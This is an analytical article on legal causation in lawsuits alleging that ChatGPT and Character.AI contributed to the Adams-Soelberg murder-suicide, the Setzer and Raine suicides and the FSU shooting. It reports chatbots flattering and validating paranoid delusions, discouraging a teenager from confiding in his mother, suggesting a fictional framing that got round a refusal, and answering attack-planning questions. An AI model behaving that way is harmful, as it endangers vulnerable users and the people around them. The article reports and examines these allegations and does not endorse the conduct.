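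Some of the lawyers' claims go well beyond the published chat logs, though the full logs may support them. Hagens Berman states on its website that ChatGPT "convinced and encouraged" Soelberg to kill his mother and then himself, and Adams's estate alleges that he stabbed himself at the chatbot's behest. Soelberg also chose what to film, and since he wanted to show that he was right, he was likely to leave out replies that contradicted him. The estate's claim that ChatGPT never suggested that he see a mental health professional therefore also depends on conversations that perhaps nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

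### Did ChatGPT start the belief, strengthen it or only record it?

Neither estate claims that ChatGPT made a healthy man ill. Adams's estate describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT first confirmed suspicions he brought to it and "before long" was suggesting new delusions. The dispute is therefore about where particular beliefs came from, especially the belief that his mother was an enemy.

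If ChatGPT started that belief, the first accusation against Adams in the logs should come from ChatGPT, and there should be no earlier sign of the belief elsewhere. The alleged sequence is consistent with this. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate alleges that the chatbot first encouraged ideas about "deep state conspirators" and a simulated alien invasion, and only later told him that his friends were trying to kill him and that his mother was spying on him.

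Adams's estate alleges that Soelberg was disturbed when the printer in her home office blinked, and that ChatGPT told him it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device that she was knowingly using against him. ChatGPT may have been the first to accuse his mother, but this can't be confirmed without the earlier messages, in which he might already have accused her himself.

There is better evidence that ChatGPT led Soelberg towards grandiose beliefs. In a transcript that his estate quotes, he writes that he "kept resisting" ChatGPT's statements that he was a genius with supernatural powers of observation. ChatGPT answers that of a thousand people walking down a street, he is the one who sees the hidden pattern. His message is only his recollection of what came before, but people don't usually say they resisted an idea they introduced.

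ChatGPT seems to have strengthened the poisoning accusation rather than created it. Soelberg raised the suspicion first, at least in that conversation, when he told ChatGPT that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him with psychedelic drugs through his car's vents. ChatGPT replied, "Erik, you're not crazy," according to *Former tech executive spoke with ChatGPT before killing mother in Connecticut murder-suicide* (Casiano, 2025). Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT then described the poisoning as part of a coordinated assassination attempt, and that at some point it listed more than ten attempts on his life.

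The most important exchange may be Soelberg's request for a clinical evaluation. His estate alleges that ChatGPT put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero" and wrote, "He believes he is being watched. He is." People who are completely certain seldom ask whether they are deluded. If he still had doubts that day, an answer urging him to see a doctor had some chance of persuading him, and the answer he received probably made him less likely to go. But he may have wanted evidence of his sanity to show other people, and the surrounding messages might clarify his motive.

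If ChatGPT only recorded the belief, Soelberg would have become just as certain and acted the same way after neutral replies. The Journal writes that he shared his suspicions as he became increasingly paranoid, which puts the paranoia first. He may also have told other people the same things, and ChatGPT may seem central mainly because it kept a transcript. But its replies also supplied new interpretations and new enemies. This shows that ChatGPT changed the content of his beliefs, but not that the change mattered. A man already sure that his mother had tried to poison him might have acted the same way without a theory about her printer.

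On the public evidence, the most convincing of the three readings of the poisoning exchange and the evaluation is that the chatbot strengthened Soelberg's delusions, but this does not establish that Adams would have lived without the chatbot.

Soelberg had lived with his mother for about seven years, through arrests and drinking, before he killed her. This weakens explanations that leave out ChatGPT, but only slightly, because his illness or drinking may also have changed in 2025.

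### Evidence that could settle it

With the full logs, researchers could see who first accused Adams, and when. Raters who could not see ChatGPT's replies could score how certain Soelberg sounded about her in each message. If his certainty rose mainly after replies that agreed with him, and stayed level after neutral ones, ChatGPT probably strengthened the belief. If it rose just as fast over days when he didn't use the chatbot, it is more likely that his illness was worsening anyway and the chats only recorded it.

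Texts, emails, searches and friends' memories would provide evidence from outside the chats. If he accused his mother in a message to a friend before his ChatGPT conversations first mentioned her, the chatbot was not the source of his suspicion, though it could still have strengthened it.

Researchers can also test how a different chatbot would have answered. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations between six language models and invented users based on 40 reported cases. Each user had two equally distressed versions, only one of them deluded. With the deluded users, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. Failures to intervene came from accepting the user's premises rather than from sympathy with the user's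 feelings.

That result helps define the but-for comparison. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to reject false premises, so the right comparison is with a chatbot that was equally warm but did not agree with Soelberg that his mother was spying on him. The study did not include GPT-4o, and the models that did well were released after GPT-4o. Rerunning Soelberg's messages through GPT-4o with and without the disputed instruction would be a closer test. Even that would show only what ChatGPT would have written, not whether Soelberg would have listened.

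### California's substantial-factor test

Both estates sued in California, where OpenAI is based. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims to depend on causation, and cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) for the test. There, a 12-year-old boy drowned in a lake on a trip with a friend's family. The jury found the hosts negligent but, after an instruction about "proximate cause", decided that their negligence had not caused his death. The California Supreme Court rejected the instruction because it could lead jurors to look for the cause nearest in time or place. It told courts to ask instead whether the negligence was a substantial factor in the harm.

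The change matters in a case like this one, where Soelberg himself directly caused both deaths. California's standard jury instruction on the test, CACI 430, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Under an optional last sentence, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

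With that sentence, the test includes the but-for test, and in most cases the two give the same result. A plaintiff in California therefore has to show more than some contribution. An estate must also show that causation is more likely than not. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), which Ayanian also cites, a California appeal court rejected a wrongful-death claim where proper medical care would have given the patient at most an even chance of survival.

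Proof that ChatGPT made Soelberg worse might not win the case. Jurors don't calculate probabilities like this, but an example shows why. Suppose a jury sees a 20% chance that ChatGPT started his belief about Adams, a 60% chance that it strengthened the belief, and a 20% chance that it only recorded it. Suppose also that the killing depended on ChatGPT's validation if ChatGPT started the belief, but not if it only recorded it. If strengthening the belief would have made the difference 60% of the time, the chance that the validation was a but-for cause is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 56%, which is enough to prove causation. If it would have made the difference only 40% of the time, the chance is 44%, which is too low.

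Under CACI 431, a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm can't escape responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. OpenAI therefore can't win by proving only that Soelberg was ill or drunk. It would have to persuade the jury that his illness and drinking would have led to the same deaths without the chatbot's validation, or that the validation contributed only trivially.

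A cause can meet the substantial-factor test but fail the but-for test when independent causes would each have been enough, as with the cousin and the chatbot in the hammer attack. In such cases, courts leave out the optional but-for sentence in CACI 430. An estate might argue that Soelberg's illness, combined with either the drinking or the chatbot's validation, would have led to the killing. On that argument, he would still have killed without the validation, so the validation would fail the but-for test, but a jury could still find it a substantial factor. The estate would need evidence that the illness and the validation were enough without the drinking, which is hard to get without toxicology.

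Even if a jury found causation, OpenAI might owe only part of the damages. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, a negligent defendant pays for losses such as a relative's companionship only in proportion to its share of fault. If a jury assigned 90% of the fault for Adams's death to her son, OpenAI would owe 10% of those damages on the negligence claim.

### Does his vulnerability help his mother's estate?

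The law has long held defendants liable for the full injury they cause, even when the victim was especially vulnerable. A careless driver who hits someone with an unusually thin skull pays for the whole injury, even though most people would have had only a bruise. California's jury instruction on the subject, CACI 3928, applies even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered a similar injury.

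Soelberg's estate can use this rule directly. OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the same replies would not have harmed a healthy user. The estate would still have to prove that the replies harmed Soelberg. Under a companion instruction, OpenAI would then owe damages only for worsening his existing illness, not for the illness itself.

Adams's estate is in a different position because she was not the one with the delusions. The rule would cover her own frailty, so OpenAI could not object that a younger woman might have survived the attack, but it does not cover her killer's state of mind. Her estate hardly needs the rule to prove factual cause, because under CACI 431 his illness already counts as one cause among several.

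The difficulty for her estate is proving proximate cause. It has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen that a user whose beliefs ChatGPT had validated might harm someone who never used it. OpenAI's figures on possible psychosis and mania suggest that there were many such users, but the company published them in October 2025, after the deaths. In April 2025, before the deaths, it had admitted that an update made GPT-4o too sycophantic. OpenAI could reply that the great majority of people with psychosis never seriously hurt anyone, and that Soelberg's crime was a superseding cause. The Florida State University shooting also raises the issue of superseding cause.

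### Two estates and two causal claims

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and 20 unnamed employees and investors in a San Francisco state court on 11 December 2025. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court on 29 December.

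Both estates allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence, but Adams's estate must connect ChatGPT to a killing. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes the federal case as focusing instead on whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide. His estate alleges that the murder-suicide would not have happened "but for" his "relationship" with ChatGPT. That claim covers the whole relationship, including parts that may have involved no fault. Under Robertson's version of the but-for test, the estate would have to show that Soelberg would have lived if ChatGPT had talked to him without validating his delusions.

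The two deaths could have different causes. If Soelberg killed himself out of horror at what he had done, whatever caused the killing also caused the suicide. But Adams's estate alleges that Soelberg hoped to be reunited with ChatGPT in an afterlife. If that is right, ChatGPT could have been a but-for cause of his suicide even if he would have killed his mother without it. His last messages might show which explanation is correct. His estate also has to answer the argument that suicide breaks the chain of legal causation, an argument central to the cases of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

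This difference has already affected the litigation. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the federal court in March 2026 to dismiss the Soelberg case as largely a copy of the Adams case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April to dismiss or pause it. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he wrote that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and harm to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging delusions and self-harm. He added that the failure-to-warn claims depend on which risk OpenAI knew about, and that the risk to Soelberg may differ from the risk to his mother.

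Seeborg decided only that both cases could proceed and made no finding on causation. His order is the latest ruling listed in Hagens Berman's timeline of the federal case, which the firm now lists under Judge William Orrick. In the state case, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped Adams's suit with eleven others on 3 February, over her estate's objection. The order also postponed any challenge to the legal sufficiency of the allegations until a new judge takes over the group.

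## The suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their parents have sued, but the law may treat a deliberate suicide as the end of the causal chain, whatever a chatbot wrote beforehand. Soelberg's estate faces the same problem. A court would also have to decide whether the chats contributed to the deaths at all.

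### Sewell Setzer's last year

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her complaint alleges that he began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after turning 14, and had become withdrawn by May or June. He spent more time alone in his room, slept too little and left his school basketball team. Late that year he saw a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

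Setzer's decline followed his chatbot use, which is consistent with the chatbot causing it. But mood disorders often begin at about his age, and a boy who is becoming depressed may withdraw into an app. School records and messages to friends from before he started using the chatbot in April 2023 would show more reliably than anyone's memory whether he was already changing.

*Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes her son Sewell Setzer's last exchange with a chatbot that had presented itself as a romantic partner. He asked, "What if I told you I could come home to you right now?" It replied, "Please do, my sweet king." Garcia found him dying minutes later.

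The timing makes this exchange strong evidence that the chatbot was on his mind, but weaker evidence that the reply changed what he did. His question suggests that he may already have decided. "Come home" has an innocent meaning too, so a reader needs the earlier chats to know what it meant to him. The New York Times reported in 2024 that when he mentioned killing himself in an earlier chat, the character told him not to talk like that. Garcia testified that her lawyers had reviewed other statements he made in his last minutes, but that she had not been allowed to see them because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

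The but-for test asks whether Setzer would still have died if the chatbot had dropped the character and urged him to talk to a person, which Garcia says it never did. A defendant could also point to the loss of his phone, which, according to the complaint, Garcia had taken away a few days earlier after trouble at school. This was a separate cause if the punishment itself upset him, but part of the chatbot's effect if he was upset at losing the chatbot. The complaint quotes a journal entry in which he wrote that he could not go a day without the character, which supports the second explanation.

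### What the Garcia ruling decided

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, is a law professor's critical summary of the ruling. It describes three points that bear on causation:

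- On the failure to warn, Conway quoted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app, and could have sought other help, if she had known its dangers. Conway held that this was enough to state a claim.
- In letting a product claim against Google proceed, Conway relied partly on an allegation that building Google's language model into the app made it defective and caused his death.
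- Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the app. This established a duty of care, which is a separate requirement from causation.

Goldman asks whether Garcia would have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app. At trial she would have had to prove that a warning would have reached her and that her response would have prevented his death. Goldman mentions no ruling in his summary on whether the suicide was a superseding cause. The court accepted that Garcia had alleged enough to continue, but it did not find that Character.AI caused the death.

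No trial followed, so the meaning of Sewell's last messages has not been tested in court. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. A company may settle because it expects to lose, but also to avoid legal costs, publicity or the release of internal documents. A family may settle to avoid years of litigation. American courts generally do not allow a settlement to be used to prove that a disputed claim was valid.

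### Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn, according to the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the lawyers for his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT later gave him detailed information about suicide methods, and describes four attempts between 22 March and 4 April 2025.

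OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company called Raine's death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) and an NBC News report, reposted by 1001rss as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, quote other parts of the answer.

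| Issue | The parents' complaint | OpenAI's answer, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier history | Quotes Adam as telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11 | Adam had several serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT |
| Directions to seek help | ChatGPT made gentle suggestions and then carried on the conversation | ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
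| Other people | ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother | Others failed to respond to obvious signs of distress |
| Safeguards | ChatGPT suggested a fictional purpose, which Adam then used to get past a refusal | Adam misused ChatGPT, ignored its warnings and tried to get round its safeguards |

### Earlier suicidal thoughts and medication

Both sides agree that Adam's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death, since by his own account he had survived such thoughts for about five years.

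Raine told ChatGPT about other recent changes in his life, the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. On 10 March, before the first attempt described in the complaint, he wrote that he had prepared to kill himself many times without going through with it, but he gave no dates. If some of those preparations came before September 2024, he was in serious danger before ChatGPT became his confidant.

Medication is a more specific alternative explanation. OpenAI said Raine was taking a drug that could worsen suicidal thoughts (Silberling, 2025, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). Ars Technica quoted OpenAI's legal answer as adding that he had told ChatGPT that he had increased the dose and that he believed the drug made him suicidal. American antidepressant labels warn of suicidal thoughts in young people, particularly when the dose changes.

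If the dose did rise, it could be a confounder, because the drug might have both made Raine feel worse and led him to write to ChatGPT more. Pharmacy records and dated messages could test this. For example, a dose increase in March could not explain heavier chatbot use in February. Even if the drug did make him worse, it and ChatGPT could belong to the same sufficient set of causes, so OpenAI would still need evidence that he would have died when he did without ChatGPT's replies.

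The words "when he did" may be important. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned in the final conversation that Adam had named 1 August as the date he planned to die. He died on 11 April. Something brought his death forward by almost four months, and hastening a death counts as causing it. His parents allege that ChatGPT had helped him take alcohol from their cabinet that night without waking them. If so, alcohol in his blood would not rule out ChatGPT as a cause, because the alcohol could be a mediator, as bromide was for the man in Seattle. But people often change such plans, and Adam had already attempted suicide several times before the date he named.

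### What his use of ChatGPT shows

The complaint links Adam's decline to a change in OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT. It alleges that on 12 February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care. His use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language.

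The order of events only partly supports the parents. They also allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January, so the February change can't have started those discussions. An earlier change, in May 2024, allegedly replaced outright refusals with an instruction to stay in the conversation. That change came before he used ChatGPT regularly, so his logs contain no earlier period for comparison.

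The tenfold increase also doesn't show that he was getting worse, because he might have been writing about everything more often. If "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use rose tenfold too, and self-harm made up roughly the same share of his messages in April as in January. OpenAI could compare many users' conversations before and after 12 February, which would be much better evidence of the change's effects than one boy's logs.

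### Did more than 100 directions to seek help make a difference?

The number of times ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help shows that it did not simply encourage him to die, but it doesn't show whether those directions had any effect. The number is also uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that a Washington Post analysis of his account data found 74 warnings against suicide. The Post and OpenAI may have counted different things, since OpenAI includes suggestions to talk to trusted people.

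In their complaint, Adam's parents give their own count, saying that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. But the name of the main American crisis line contains the word "suicide", so a reply urging him to call it could add to this total. ChatGPT also tends to write much more than its users do. Tuquero (2025), for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes a 384-word reply to a short message from Adam about his brother. Neither side's count shows what Adam did after reading the replies.

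An investigator would need to find out what Raine did each time ChatGPT directed him to seek help, such as whether he contacted someone, stopped writing for the night, or rephrased the question. A comparison with similar moments when ChatGPT gave no such direction would be biased against the directions, because ChatGPT presumably gave them when he sounded most at risk. More harm would then follow them even if they helped.

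Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety nonprofit, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing to chat does not interrupt harmful engagement. This is an expert's opinion, but OpenAI has acknowledged that some safeguards weaken in long conversations. Adam was allegedly spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March.

An exchange in the complaint, from about two weeks before he died, is better evidence of an effect. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." There was a specific alternative to this reply. If ChatGPT had told him to show his family that night, they might have found out and got him treatment. To prove causation, his parents would still have to show that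 he would probably have followed that advice, and that he would then have survived.

OpenAI could use another part of the logs against this argument. MLex reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the lawsuit, said Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted. NBC reports that OpenAI blames others for failing to respond. If Adam was right that people had ignored him, another attempt to reach someone might have failed too. But a boy who believed nobody else was listening may also have given ChatGPT's replies more weight.

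### Misuse and selective quotation

According to Futurism, OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit argued that, if anything can be called a cause, Adam's "misuse" caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. But ChatGPT could still have contributed to Adam's death even if he broke those terms. In California, product misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause. OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen a use its own terms prohibit.

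According to the complaint, ChatGPT offered to help if Adam was asking for a story, and he then said he was building a character. If the full logs confirm this order, ChatGPT showed him how to get around its safeguard. If he had already used the fiction excuse in earlier chats, OpenAI's account that he bypassed the safeguard himself becomes more convincing. Either way, a jury that finds ChatGPT contributed to his death could reduce the damages for his share of the fault.

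OpenAI also says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it says it gave the court the transcripts under seal, and adds in a December update that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The amended complaint shows how selecting from a chat log can change the impression it gives. Its opening pages say that ChatGPT told Adam he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to draft a suicide note. A longer quotation later shows that ChatGPT had first said his parents would carry the weight of his death for the rest of their lives. The fuller reply is still dangerous, but it is less one-sided than the summary. The complaint also dates this exchange to five days before Adam's death in one place and to 10 April, the day before he died, in another. Elsewhere it reduces one of ChatGPT's refusals to a few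 words in brackets, then quotes at length the harmful reply that followed.

OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is also selective, because it is a count of the best replies among thousands. Neither a few terrible passages nor a count of good ones shows what the conversations were like as a whole. Raters who did not know which side had hired them could assess that by scoring a random sample of chats from each week and every chat from the last few days.

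J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, stressed to Tuquero that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to before he died. But under *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, jurors should not favour a cause just because it came last.

### When suicide breaks the causal chain

Under the traditional rule, a person who negligently injures someone is not liable for the victim's later suicide, because the victim's choice is a superseding cause. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a man injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months after the crash. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railway's negligence, was the proximate cause of his death.

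Courts have since developed three main exceptions. A defendant may be liable if their wrongful conduct left the person unable to understand or resist the act of suicide. Hospitals and jails may be liable because they have a duty to protect people in their care, and that duty would mean little if they could avoid liability by pointing to the suicide they failed to prevent. Some states also hold a defendant liable for a suicide that follows deliberate cruelty.

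California's leading case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A state appeal court held that a negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could have controlled it, but may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, the conduct need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide.

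The negligence rule is awkward for the Raines because their best evidence that the danger was foreseeable, Adam's messages to ChatGPT about dates and plans, also lets OpenAI argue that he acted deliberately. His parents could answer that he was 16, had made repeated attempts within a few weeks and was no longer in control. They could also argue that a case in which a product helps someone plan a suicide differs from one in which a careless injury leaves someone in despair, because suicide is the danger that safeguards against self-harm are meant to prevent.

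OpenAI may also rely on *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a 24-year-old man before his suicide had no duty to refer him to a professional. The case would help OpenAI against a claim that it merely failed to get Adam help, but would help less against the allegation that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and advised him to hide his plan.

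Florida courts also generally recognise no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless there is a special relationship, such as custody or medical care. In *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016), a patient killed herself the day after telling her doctor's office that she felt unwell and had stopped taking an antidepressant. The Florida Supreme Court held that the doctor owed her proper care and that the foreseeability of her suicide was a question of proximate cause, which juries normally decide.

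Garcia could have used that decision to argue that a jury should decide the same question about Character.AI. The company could have replied that an app is not a doctor. Garcia would also have had to prove factual causation, because Florida's standard jury instructions require proof that the death would not have happened but for the negligence. She could not avoid the suicide rule by alleging deliberate cruelty. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

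### Commonwealth v. Carter

A Massachusetts criminal case shows that words can be a legal cause of another person's suicide. Conrad Roy, 18, killed himself in July 2014 after his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, 17, spent weeks encouraging him to do it by message. He had a history of depression and had attempted suicide before. Partway through the final attempt, he stopped because he was frightened. Carter later wrote to a friend that she had told him by phone to continue.

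In 2017, after a trial without a jury, Judge Lawrence Moniz convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter. He found that Roy had broken what he called the "chain of self-causation" by stopping, and that Carter had then caused the death by telling him to go on and failing to call for help. The conviction therefore did not rest on her weeks of encouraging messages alone. The state's highest court upheld it in 2019.

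Roy's illness and earlier attempts did not prevent that finding, just as Adam's history does not rule out a contribution from ChatGPT. The finding depended on evidence that Roy had changed his mind and that Carter then persuaded him to go through with it. Sewell's last exchange resembles the phone call in its timing, but the published part does not show that he stopped and then continued because of the reply. Adam's message about wanting someone to stop him is closer to Roy's hesitation, though Adam sent it about two weeks before his death.

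*Carter* is also a limited precedent. It doesn't bind courts in California or Florida, and prosecutors had to prove that Carter herself acted recklessly. The Raines need to prove only that ChatGPT more likely than not caused Adam's death, but they must connect the death to a fault in ChatGPT's design or OpenAI's warnings about it.

### The coordinated California cases

The Raine case is one of the eleven that the San Francisco court grouped with the Adams suit in February 2026 as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431). According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Matthew Raine also opposed the grouping, while OpenAI supported it. The two sides still had to discuss unresolved evidence disputes while they waited for a trial judge. The order set no trial date and did not rule on causation.

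Coordination lets the families share evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o, which may help with general causation, but they still need evidence about each user. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original request concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. There is little appellate authority on harm from chatbots, according to the request, so an early ruling on suicide as a superseding cause could affect many of the families.

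The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions, and that the conversations convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. A court assessing that claim would need to know whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced the idea, and whether Mathias already believed it. According to KQED, the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

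## The Florida State University shooting

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire around the student union at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. He killed Robert Morales, the university's dining coordinator, and Tiru Chabba, 45, a food-service executive visiting the campus, and wounded at least six other people. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. Unlike Soelberg's chats, Ikner's published chats contain no shared delusion. They are mostly questions and answers, so the dispute is partly about whether supplying factual information can cause a killing.

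Ikner has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty (Payne, 2025, *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed*). It is therefore still an allegation that he was the gunman, though the plaintiffs in the civil suits assume it. The trial has been moved from November 2025 to June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). At a hearing in May 2026, his lawyer said he could not yet list his expert witnesses, partly because of the chat logs and the state's investigation of OpenAI. WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting made his first in-person* (2026) reports that the judge did not think the case was complicated.

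### Ikner's history

When Ikner was 10, his biological mother took him to Norway in breach of a court order, and she was later sentenced to 200 days in jail, according to the Florida television station WPTV. The Tallahassee station WTXL quotes an affidavit in which his father told the authorities that the boy had developmental delays and took medication for several conditions, including ADHD and a growth hormone disorder. The affidavit describes him as a child in 2015 and is very little evidence of his state of mind at 20.

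Ikner's politics are better documented. A member of a political club told CNN, in an interview carried by KION, that the club had asked him to leave a couple of years before the shooting because his remarks made people uncomfortable. KEYT reports that he defended the use of Nazi symbols. The lawsuits focus on his ChatGPT use in the last year or so before the shooting, so the chatbot probably did not give him these views. But holding extreme views is different from planning to kill, and the authorities had not announced a motive when those reports appeared.

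Ikner also had access to guns. Payne reports that, according to investigators, he used the former service weapon of his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. KEYT quotes the sheriff as saying that Ikner had taken part in several of the office's training programmes and that his access to weapons was no surprise. *FSU shooting victim files lawsuit against university's board of trustees* (Boettcher, 2026) reports that an injured graduate student blames the university's trustees and sued them in September 2026. All of these factors could have contributed to the shooting along with ChatGPT.

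### The alleged chats

Most of the published detail about the chats comes from people who are suing OpenAI. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued the company and Ikner in May 2026. Survivors sued later, including Alianna Grant in June and Reese Gourley in August. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) describes Gourley's case. One of the most detailed accounts is the *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) of Madison Askins, a bystander injured in the attack.

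Askins alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT for months, for homework, exercise plans and relationship advice. He told it that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied. ChatGPT advised him to seek therapy but referred him to a suicide hotline only twice, though he asked many questions about suicide. He also discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings with it. He uploaded photographs of guns and asked about their use, the publicity a school shooting would attract, and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the shooting, he allegedly asked what would happen to the gunman after a shooting at FSU and, shortly before the attack, how to operate one of the guns.

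Accounts of these exchanges differ. Prosecutors cited in an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) say that ChatGPT advised Ikner on where and when he would find the most potential victims. Askins's complaint describes Ikner asking when a building is busy and ChatGPT answering. The two accounts are equivalent only if Ikner's earlier messages had made his purpose clear.

### Did ChatGPT encourage him?

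The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT made Ikner more willing to kill and more able to do so, and each allegation needs its own evidence.

Askins says that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" the shooting, but her account of the chats quotes no reply in which ChatGPT urges him to hurt anyone. OpenAI denies any encouragement. Her case for encouragement therefore depends on less direct influence, such as flattering replies that made ChatGPT seem like a supportive friend, and long descriptions of the national attention that a shooting at FSU would receive. One of these descriptions ended with an offer to go into more detail. Such a description might have been an incentive to a young man who had already asked whether a student's suicide would make the local news. He might equally have learned nothing from it that he hadn't seen on television after other shootings.

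The complaint also cites the overly flattering GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting, so it can't have influenced Ikner. Askins would need evidence that the earlier version was too agreeable as well.

The last hour may be more important than the preceding months. According to the complaint, Ikner reached a campus car park at about 11:00 and stayed for almost an hour. The complaint alleges "upon information and belief" that he was using ChatGPT during that time, which means the lawyers think this is true but can't yet prove it. If he was hesitating, a reply that asked what he was about to do might have stopped him, much as Conrad Roy's hesitation mattered in *Carter*. But he had probably already decided if he was only waiting for the building to fill up.

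### The replacement question

OpenAI's public defence is that ChatGPT gave factual answers that "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", as its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press. This raises the replacement question of whether the attack would have been prevented, delayed, smaller or unchanged if ChatGPT had refused to answer but the same facts were available through a web search. This is the but-for test with the added assumption that Ikner could look elsewhere after the refusal.

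The answer depends on what he asked.

| Subject of the question | Where else he could have learned it | Likely result of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| When the student union was busy | His own experience as a student there | Unchanged, or smaller if he would have picked a quieter time |
| How to operate the first gun | Published material, people he knew | No fewer gunshot wounds from that gun, because it failed to fire |
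| How to operate the handgun | The same | Unchanged or briefly delayed |
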